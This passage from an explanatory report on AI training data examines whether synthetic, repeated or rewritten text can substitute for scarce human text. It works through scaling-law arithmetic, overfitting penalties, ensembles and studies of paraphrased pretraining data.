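AlphaZero also never ran out of suitable problems, because its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. Ari Morcos, who runs the data company DatologyAI, told WBUR that synthetic data is useful only if it reflects the underlying reality. AlphaZero's data did, because every game it played was a real game of Go or chess, but a language model can easily write a fluent history essay that misrepresents what happened.

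Programming and mathematics are the closest to board games. Tests can show whether a program works, and proof checkers such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language. But Branwen noted that Lean cannot distinguish a valuable theorem from a true statement that nobody needs. In a separate discussion of whether models could prove new results for their successors to train on, one participant thought the main difficulty would be finding enough sensible statements to prove.

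Another of Branwen's critics suspected that the questions and answers used to train o1 came mostly from human experts. If so, people would have to keep writing harder problems, and the method could not go far beyond what they could answer. The critic was guessing about an unpublished training process. Even so, to resemble AlphaZero, the loop would need a supply of new problems and reliable judgments that does not depend on people.

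### How quickly the gains can shrink

Whether the loop will keep improving models depends on how the gain from each round compares with the gain from the round before, so showing that one round improves a model is not enough to show that later rounds will.

Suppose that each round gains a fraction g of what the previous round gained. If the first round gains G, the second gains gG, the third g²G, and so on. When g is below 1, the total over any number of rounds approaches but never exceeds:

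G / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the limit is G / 0.5, or twice the first gain. If the first round added 10 points, the total gain would be at most 20, and the first four rounds would supply almost 19 of those points. If g is 0.9, the limit is ten times the first gain, or 100 points, and reaching 90 would take 22 rounds. If g is 1 or more, there is no limit. At exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and above 1, each round adds more than the last.

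The table gives the total gain as a multiple of the first round's gain.

| Rounds completed | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 8.78 | 20 | 57.3 |
| Limit | 2 | 10 | none | none |

After three rounds, a loop that will eventually stall at ten times its first gain is only about 10% behind one that will never stall. Benchmark results vary enough that a developer could easily miss that difference. A few successful generations of reasoning models are therefore enough to rule out a low g, but not to show that g is 1 or more.

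The model is a simplification, since g may change from one round to the next. It might fall as the easy problems run out, or recover when a developer moves to a larger model, as Zuckerberg's answer implies. The measurement scale also matters, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must eventually stop rising, even if the AI's ability keeps rising.

A loop with g at 0.9 would produce ten times the first gain in total. That might be enough to transform mathematics or programming, even though models could not improve this way indefinitely.

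### What the argument depends on

For bigger models, the most important unknown is how much fresh human text a synthetic token can replace in pretraining. If it replaces only a small fraction of a human token, training each model on data from earlier ones could keep improving reasoning but do little to reduce the scaling law's penalty for limited text.

The loop also depends on better models writing better training data. If a successor learned as much from a weak generator as from a strong one, its improvement would not help train the next model, and developers could increase the gains only by generating more data or choosing it better. Errors could also build up across generations until they outweighed the gains, which is the concern behind research on model collapse.

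If developers can't reliably select good outputs in subjects where no program can check the answer, training models on earlier models' outputs will improve general ability only as far as skill in mathematics and programming transfers to other subjects.

Finally, later rounds may need more compute. If each round took ten times as much as the last, the fourth would take a thousand times as much as the first, even in a loop with g equal to 1.

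## How far bigger models can go on a fixed amount of human text

If the supply of human text stopped growing and nobody trained on synthetic data, a developer could still train a larger model on the same text, repeat the text more times, or change the training method so that the model learns more from each pass. Each of these works up to a point. If the Chinchilla law holds at that scale, the first tenfold increase in model size after the text ran out would still use compute fairly efficiently, but later increases would gain much less.

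### A larger model on the same text

Epoch AI illustrates this case with a toy model that applies Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to a training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens. As the number of parameters grows, the loss falls and then levels off. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same loss through compute-optimal scaling, with unlimited text, would take up to about a hundred times more compute.

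The loss levels off because a larger model reduces only the size penalty, A/N^a, and not the text penalty, B/D^b. Take a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter would use all 300 trillion tokens. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give:

text penalty = 410.7 / (3 × 10^14)^0.28 ≈ 0.036

size penalty = 406.4 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.34 ≈ 0.013

Even an infinitely large model would remove only the 0.013, about a quarter of the avoidable loss.

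With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the size penalty is still about 0.013, but the text penalty, which only more text can reduce, falls sharply to about 0.010. An infinitely large model would therefore remove more than half of the avoidable loss. How far the text penalty falls is uncertain, because their estimate of B, 2,085, has a standard error of 1,293.

The table uses the corrected constants and keeps the text at 300 trillion tokens. The last column gives the compute that would reach the same loss if text were unlimited.

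| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Compute for the same loss with unlimited text (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 0.0125 | 0.0105 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 150 trillion | 2.7 × 10^29 | 0.0056 | 0.0105 | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| 1,500 trillion | 2.7 × 10^30 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | 6.5 × 10^29 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0.0105 | 2.2 × 10^30 |

Training the model with 150 trillion parameters takes about 1.4 times as much compute as a developer with unlimited text would need to reach the same loss. With 1,500 trillion parameters, the ratio rises to about four. The limit in the last row corresponds to roughly 80 times the compute in the first row, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. A shortage of text would therefore make the second tenfold increase in parameters a poor use of compute, but not the first.

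Small differences in loss, like those in the table, can matter. Under the same constants, Chinchilla's avoidable loss was about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Removing the 15-trillion-parameter model's entire size penalty would lower its loss by about half as much. Nobody knows whether an equal reduction in loss would improve ability as much when loss is already this much lower.

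Cost may stop developers from building bigger models well before they reach any limit implied by the scaling law, because a dense model with 150 trillion parameters needs ten times as much computation to generate each token as one with 15 trillion.

The toy model also assumes that the size and text penalties add together, and it applies their sum to models about a thousand times larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) compares this law with one in which the effects of size and text interact. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla law had about three times the other law's error when predicting the loss of models larger than those used for fitting. The true limit could therefore be some way above or below Epoch AI's estimate.

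### Repeating the text

The 300 trillion tokens are about 100 trillion distinct tokens counted three times each, so multiplying the total again for further passes would count the repetition twice. The factor of three may itself be too low or too high.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of how far models can go on a fixed amount of text. The researchers trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size on one pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated text finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

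To extend the Chinchilla law to repeated text, they replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula approximates a rule stated in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. When R* is 15, that fraction is one-sixteenth, or about 6%. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

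By this formula, a little over three passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens would be worth 300 trillion fresh ones, and 16 passes would be worth about 1,050 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues were therefore cautious in capping the factor at 5. But the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that hold for new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs with too many passes or parameters, including runs of 44 passes. They chose not to model this because they expected that suitable changes to training would prevent it.

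Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The text penalty now treats repeated tokens as fresh. The last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. P is a fitted constant. In the fullest version of the law, the overfitting penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats, so each extra pass adds more to it than the last.

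This law has a best number of passes. Each extra pass reduces the text penalty by less than the one before, but in the simplest version it always adds P × N/U to the overfitting charge. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance:

best number of passes = (b × B × U^(1−b) / (P × N))^(1/(1+b))

If b is 0.366, as in the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling the model's size while keeping the same text reduces the best number of passes over it by about 40%.

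Lovelace and colleagues tested their full law by training the model that each of three laws predicted would be best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The last column gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
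| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The largest model did best, even though it saw the text the fewest times. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended using most extra compute for more passes over the text and less for more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the earlier law, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and fitted the new runs poorly. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in loss among single-pass runs, while constants refitted to the same runs explained 99%. The two analyses agreed after the refit. At least in small experiments, a shortage of text can be a reason to build a bigger model.

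Other experiments confirm that the best number of passes changes with model size, though not always in the same direction. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated 100 million tokens of specialised text, mixed with general web text that made up a fifth of the training tokens. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss, a very large difference. A simple law fitted to the smaller models had predicted that 4 passes would be best at this size, but 4 did worse than 8, so such laws can also overstate how quickly larger models overfit.

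*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size if training tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The decline that Wang and Kanamori found came from enlarging a model without adding specialised text.

Scarce text can also be repeated more safely when it is mixed with plentiful general text. In more than 2,000 runs, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that scarce text in such a mixture could be repeated 15 to 20 times. Larger models overfitted faster but still learned more from the scarce text than smaller ones did. Mixing helps a developer who is short of Swahili or mathematical text, but it helps less if all human text is scarce, because there would be no plentiful text to mix in.

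The small experiments also exaggerate the danger of overfitting in one respect. In Lovelace and colleagues' tests, the models sized according to their law had between 1.4 and 12 parameters per distinct token. A model with 15 trillion parameters and 100 trillion distinct tokens would have only 0.15 parameters per distinct token, so in the simplest version of the law the overfitting penalty for each repeat would be roughly 9 to 80 times smaller. The benefit of each repeat would also be smaller, because a model trained on that much text has less to gain from more.

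### Training methods for scarce text

Muennighoff and colleagues' guess that better training could prevent overfitting has held up fairly well. The simplest remedy is stronger weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. The stronger setting does worse when a model sees its text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

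Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed amount of text if compute were free. They began with 200 million tokens and the standard recipe of more passes and more parameters. Its best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, the larger models kept improving. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. They fitted the results with a curve:

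L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters, so the curve predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

Combining several models into an ensemble worked better still. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text, then averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, already had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

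The team measured each recipe's data efficiency by asking how much more text the standard recipe would need to match its loss.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Of the models the team trained, a single 1.4-billion-parameter model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and an ensemble of five was 3.75 times as data-efficient. The standard recipe already repeats its text, so these gains are in addition to the benefit of repetition.

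Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member must process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one or a group. They generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36 and the best ordinary model of the same size 3.57, so distillation kept 83% of the gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run the ensemble. The generated text is synthetic data, but all the information in it came from the original 200 million tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that joining an ensemble brought further gains for models trained on rephrased text, but not for a model taught by another of its own size.

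Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the gain stayed at about fivefold. If the same gain held for the full stock of human text, it would cut the text penalty by about 45%, or postpone the shortage by just under two years at the recent growth rate of training sets.

Later work has improved on these methods. In March 2026, the research company Q Labs announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. This tenfold gain in data efficiency required 180 parameters per training token.

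Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, asked how to divide a limited compute budget between model size, passes over the data and ensemble members. They noticed that under Lovelace and colleagues' law, with 100 million distinct tokens, the best achievable loss stops falling at a budget of about 10^18 FLOP and then rises as the budget grows, because a larger model and more passes both increase the overfitting penalty. A developer could leave the extra compute unused, so in practice more compute would stop helping rather than make the model worse. For large enough training sets, the same law predicts that the loss keeps falling.

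Baron and colleagues blame part of the problem on using the same weight decay for every run. They fitted a rule that raises weight decay for larger models and more passes. With 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. The new rule combined with ensembles reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at ten times the budget. With tuned weight decay but no ensembles, extra compute also stopped helping eventually, though at a higher budget than with the older recipe.

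### Compute and time at full scale

These methods need an enormous amount of compute relative to the text they use. Kim and colleagues' largest single model had seven parameters per distinct token, about 140 times the usual compute-optimal ratio. At that ratio, a model trained on 100 trillion distinct tokens would have 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over that text, as they did with their model, would take 3.4 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

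Baron and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for when a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile:

C ≈ 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and for 100 trillion it is about 6 × 10^30. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the rule to a training set 250,000 times larger than any they used. It suggests that a developer who had just run out of text would do better to enlarge the model first and turn to ensembles much later.

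Time could be a tighter limit than compute. Min (2026) studied batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to limit memorising. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion distinct tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Cutting the documents into new sequences for each pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary raised the best number of passes to 32 and lowered the loss to 2.946.

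But a model's adjustments must happen one after another, and smaller batches require more of them. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens. The best recipe would take about 214 passes through the data and 340 million adjustments. At 2.1 seconds per adjustment, training would last 22.6 years on 6,144 NVIDIA H100 chips. The total compute would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, so the obstacle for a leading developer would be the training time rather than the compute. Min presents this as an illustration, since the experiments covered only dense models and no more than 3 billion distinct tokens.

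A developer with a deadline could use larger batches and accept a somewhat higher loss. Training an ensemble is another way to use more compute without lengthening the run, because its members can train at the same time on separate chips.

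## Whether rewritten text can replace new human text

A developer can delay the overfitting that comes with repeated text by having a model rewrite each document, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. Rewrites need no new human text and are easier to produce in bulk than most synthetic data because the source document supplies the content.

Researchers disagree about how much new human text rewritten text can replace. A scaling law that Qin and colleagues published in July 2026 implies that rewrites add almost nothing for a model with 7 billion parameters and the usual amount of text. Three months later, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on several mixtures and got the best result when rewrites made up about a third of the text.

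### How rewriting works

The developer gives a model, called the rewriter, a document and an instruction such as "turn this into a list of frequently asked questions". Suppose the document is this invented passage from a gardening site:

Many gardeners let seed potatoes sprout before planting, which is called chitting. The potatoes stand in egg boxes in a cool, light room for about six weeks, until the shoots are 2 to 3 cm long. They go into the ground 10 cm deep once the soil has warmed up.

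An FAQ version might read:

> What is chitting? It means letting seed potatoes sprout before you plant them. How long does it take? About six weeks in a cool, light room. How deep should I plant them? About 10 cm, once the soil is warm.

The same passage as a table:

| Stage | Where | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chitting | Egg boxes in a cool, light room | Shoots reach 2 to 3 cm, after about six weeks |
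| Planting | 10 cm deep in warm soil | |

And as a tutorial:

> Stand the seed potatoes in egg boxes in a cool, light room for about six weeks, until the shoots are 2 to 3 cm long. When the soil has warmed up, plant the potatoes 10 cm deep.

The developer can get more versions by changing the instruction or by running the same one again, since the model's output varies from run to run.

Real rewrites are often worse than these. Roberts and colleagues print several examples from models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. According to one source page, removing the tonsils may help a child who keeps getting sore throats, but the rewriter's table lists the operation as a self-care step. In a maths exercise, another rewriter multiplied 62 by 5 and got 252. The team did not measure how common such errors are.

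Rewrites could help a model because new wording is harder to memorise, which makes the model more likely to learn the content. They may also add kinds of text that the original web pages rarely contain, such as worked problems or tables. The rewriter may also add knowledge from its own training. That would help someone using a better model to train a small one, but it would be much less useful to a developer whose best model is already the leading one.

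Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced the approach in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), and reported that it made pretraining about three times faster.

### A third of the mixture

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the approach much more widely, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite unfiltered web pages from Common Crawl, either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers.

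At the larger token budgets, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of their training text was rewrites than when all of it was web text. Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than models trained on the original pages. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites was about 30% for the clear-English version. For the question-and-answer version, the best share fell from about 50% to about 30% as models and training sets grew. The 30% is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

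The team also had the model write textbook chapters from keywords instead of restating a source document. Models trained only on these chapters had notably higher losses than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds did not. Staying close to a human document seems to help, at least with a generator of this size.

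The gains are likely to be smaller in practice. Unfiltered Common Crawl is full of menus, adverts and broken text, so part of the benefit probably came from cleaning it up, and leading developers already filter their web text heavily.

Kang and colleagues also left out the compute spent on rewriting. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter uses about 2.8 × 10^10 operations to read a source token and write a new one, whereas training a 1-billion-parameter model on the new token uses 6 × 10^9. If a third of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting and training together use about 2.6 times as much compute as training alone. This reduces a speed-up of 5 to 10 times to a saving of 2 to 4 times, unless the developer reuses the rewrites for other models.

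Their results also gave an early hint that larger models may benefit less from rewritten text. With the training text held at 50 billion tokens, their fitted curves predicted that large models would do worse when trained on rewrites alone than on web text, and slightly worse when trained on two-thirds rewrites than on one-third.

### A ceiling on what paraphrases can add

Qin and colleagues built this kind of decline into a scaling law. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of human text, then added either repeats of that text or up to 16 paraphrases of each document. Their law treats each added token as a fraction of a fresh one:

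L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + η × D')^b

D is the number of human tokens, D' the number of added tokens, and η a value between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, two added tokens are worth one fresh one. The value of η falls as the developer adds more:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is D'/D, the ratio of added text to original text. The first few tokens added by repetition or paraphrasing are worth almost as much as fresh text, but however many the developer adds, their total value never exceeds R* times the size of the original corpus.

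Muennighoff and colleagues had used a constant ceiling of about 15 for repetition. Qin and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the model and on how much human text the model has:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

| | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10.93 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 |

Consider a model with 600 million parameters and 20 human tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens in all. For paraphrasing:

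ln R* = 30.50 − 1.52 × ln 20 − 1.30 × ln(6 × 10^8) ≈ −0.33

so R* is about 0.72. Even unlimited paraphrasing would be worth no more than 8.6 billion extra tokens of human text. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

| Parameters | Human tokens | Most that paraphrasing can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.72 times the corpus | 4.0 times |
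| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.03 times | 1.5 times |

Based on these figures, paraphrasing is already the worse choice for models with 600 million parameters and is nearly useless at 7 billion. Qin and colleagues recommend it only for small models with little training text.

The row for 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments was about a twelfth of that size. To test how well the law extrapolates, the team fitted it to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. Under the same law, unlimited paraphrasing would lower the loss of the 600-million-parameter model above by about 5% in total. An 8% error could therefore easily hide a useful gain or a harmful effect at 7 billion parameters.

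The formula also implies that the larger model can gain at most the equivalent of 4 billion tokens, about half as much as the smaller model gains, even though it has nearly 12 times as much human text to paraphrase. This could be true if paraphrases mainly supply a limited set of lessons that a large corpus already contains, but the fitted curve could also be too steep.

The decline comes from the growing corpus rather than the growing model, although both grow together at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula for paraphrasing reduces to K × D^−1.52 × N^0.22, so with the corpus held fixed, a larger model would gain slightly more from the same paraphrases. A developer who has run out of text and wants a bigger model is in this situation. But corpus size has a much larger effect than model size. At 100 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times the largest corpus in the experiments,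 paraphrases would be worthless under the formula for any model likely to be built.

### A law for the best share of rewrites

Roberts and colleagues instead asked what share of the training tokens should be rewrites when a developer has plenty of human text. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and a public set of rewrites by SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each rewrite was an FAQ, a table, a tutorial or a maths exercise. Qin and colleagues had used the instruction-following version of the same rewriter and mostly the same styles, so rewriting quality is unlikely to explain the different results.

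Their law is:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(f) + F

D now counts all training tokens, human and rewritten, and f is the share that are rewrites. F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, and is zero when human text is plentiful. The important change is that E, the loss of an ideal predictor, now depends on f:

E(f) = E0 − u × ln(1 − (1 − p) × f) − v × ln(q + (1 − q) × f)

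The part with u is the harm from removing human text, which covers some of the test material better than the rewrites do. The part with v is the benefit of adding rewrites, which cover other material better. The constants p and q describe how much of each kind of material is in the source that covers it less well.

The law measures loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of test text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The test, called Paloma, averages 16 sources that include encyclopedias, web pages, social media and code. The team's fitted constants give these values:

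| Share of rewrites | E, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.790 |

The minimum is at 33% rewritten text, close to the share that Kang and colleagues found, but the first 10% produces more than nine-tenths of the improvement. This suggests that rewrites help here more by adding something FineWeb-Edu lacks than by replacing human text in bulk.

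To compare budgets fairly, the team charged for generation:

total compute = 6ND + 4 × M × f × D

M is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The factor of 4 covers reading the source and writing the new version, assuming both are the same length. The estimate does not include training the rewriter.

When the compute used for rewriting counts toward the budget, the best share of rewritten text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The share rises because the rewriter stays the same size while the model being trained grows. At 10^19 FLOP, the best model has about 550 million parameters, so producing a rewritten token takes about twice as much compute as training on it. For a 22-billion-parameter model, producing the token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. If rewriting took no compute, the best share would be about 33% at every budget. In the law, the benefit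 of rewrites is the same at every scale by assumption, so the rise is not evidence that larger models benefit more from them.

The assumption of a constant benefit has some support. When the team subtracted the loss of the models trained only on human text, the gains from rewriting lay close to a single curve over a 3,333-fold range of training compute. The gains did not show the rapid decline that Qin and colleagues found, although the two experiments measured different things.

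### The 22-billion-parameter run

The largest test used four models with about 22 billion parameters, each trained on 76 billion tokens. They differed only in the share of rewritten text in their training data. The average loss on Paloma was 1.061 bits per byte with no rewrites, 0.983 with 32%, 0.988 with 50% and 1.052 with 100%. The law, fitted to runs with at most a thirtieth of the compute, had predicted the loss at 32% to within 1.1%. All four runs used the same training compute, and generating the rewrites for the 32% run added less than 2% to that.

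The average hides large differences between sources:

| Test source | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| RedPajama, a broad web mixture | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4, English web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Half of the 16 sources account for about 96% of the improvement. They are programming languages, five kinds of social media and two broad mixtures, all fairly different from educational web pages. On the other eight, the average gain is less than 0.01 bits per byte. When the team fitted the law to each source separately, the best share for C4, Wikipedia and another set of web pages was zero at every budget they measured.

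The rewrites also barely improved knowledge. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exams and reasoning questions was 61.9% without them and 62.2% with them. Loss fell sharply on mathematics, from 1.33 to 0.84, and on code, from 1.04 to 0.59, but FineWeb-Edu contains little of either and SmolLM2 had trained on collections of both. A developer who already had good mathematical text and code would probably see much smaller gains.

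When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection, losses on Paloma were lower in every matched comparison. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and the estimated gain from using them fell from 0.083 bits per byte to 0.006. These results suggest that better human text leaves less for rewriting to add, though the models all had fewer than 700 million parameters.

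### Whether a model can surpass its rewriter

Rewriting would be no use for training a new leading model if a model could never do better than the one that rewrote its text. Roberts and colleagues report that the 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewritten text had a lower loss than the rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on 10 of the 16 sources, after about a tenth as much training compute. Its average loss was still slightly higher.

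This result is weaker than it sounds. The model trained on human text alone also beat the rewriter on 6 of the 16 sources, so the rewrites account for only four of the ten wins. The rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, had also been further trained to follow instructions, which raised its loss on ordinary text. The 22-billion-parameter model beat the version from before that training on only three sources. The larger model also has 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, so one would expect it to do better on some sources.

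A separate experiment with scarce text is better evidence, because the rewriter had no advantage in size and almost none in outside knowledge.

### Rewriting a fixed corpus

In this experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. At each of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a model on one pass over this text. They then trained that model to rewrite documents, using 7 million tokens of examples that a much stronger model had produced from 1,000 of the documents. The model rewrote the whole corpus many times, and they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites.

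These rewriters were not very good. Two AI judges preferred their output to SmolLM2's only 28% to 39% of the time. Even so, at every size, the model trained on the best mixture had a lower loss than the best model trained on human text alone. The new models also consistently outperformed their rewriters, though they were trained with more compute.

Developers with more compute for a fixed corpus should use a larger share of that compute for rewriting. In the largest runs, each 3-billion-parameter model had enough compute for 24 passes over the corpus. The model trained only on repeated human text overfitted badly and finished with a loss of 1.512, and even its best saved checkpoint had a loss of 1.241. The best mixture was 71% rewrites and finished at about 1.165. Generating the rewrites used about a third of the compute, and the rest went to nearly five passes over the human text and one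 pass over 58 billion tokens of rewrites, about 12 times the size of the corpus. With enough compute for only three passes, the best share of rewrites was 13%.

Rewrites took longer to help with knowledge. On the exam and reasoning questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on human text alone, until the training budget exceeded six passes over that text.

The comparison may understate how well repeating text works. The team set the training parameters by a rule tuned on one small reference model and did not retune weight decay for runs that repeated text. Stronger weight decay, as Kim and colleagues used, might close part of the gap.

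Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, also trained the rewriter. Their method, SynPro, pretrains a model on human and rewritten text until the model stops improving. It then updates the rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding output that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the current model. The updated rewriter adds a new batch of text to the training set, and pretraining continues. Gains stopped after about three rounds.

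One method estimates how useful each rewrite is by briefly training a copy of the current model on a reference set and measuring how much the copy's loss on that rewrite falls. A large fall suggests that the model learns similar things from both, so training on the rewrite should help with whatever the reference set represents.

The SynPro experiments used models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each given a tenth of the human text that would be compute-optimal for it. SynPro made that text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simple repetition did, measured by how much fresh text would give the same benchmark results. The two larger models did better than models trained on the same amount of entirely fresh text.

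Some of that advantage may come from outside the corpus. The rewriters started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which had already trained on other text. The reference set was a collection of instruction tasks that did not overlap with the nine benchmarks but may have steered the rewrites towards similar kinds of question. Roberts and colleagues cite a cleaner test by Zitong Yang and colleagues, who trained a generator only on the pretraining corpus and found that the documents it generated still improved a 3-billion-parameter model.

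### Why the two laws disagree

Roberts and colleagues present their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against the forecast that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Qin and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Dolma 3 | FineWeb-Edu |
| Test text | Unseen documents from Dolma 3 | 16 outside sources |
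| Largest model | 600 million parameters | 22 billion parameters |
| Use of rewrites | Added to a fixed corpus | Replaced plentiful human text, or extended a fixed corpus |
| Compute for rewriting | Not counted | Counted |

The test text probably matters most. Qin and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text they trained on, so rewrites could not help by adding a kind of text that the training data lacked. Roberts and colleagues tested on many kinds of text that FineWeb-Edu lacks. Their law implies that the best share of rewrites would be zero if human text were plentiful and the test text matched the human training text exactly. So both results could be correct for their own tests.

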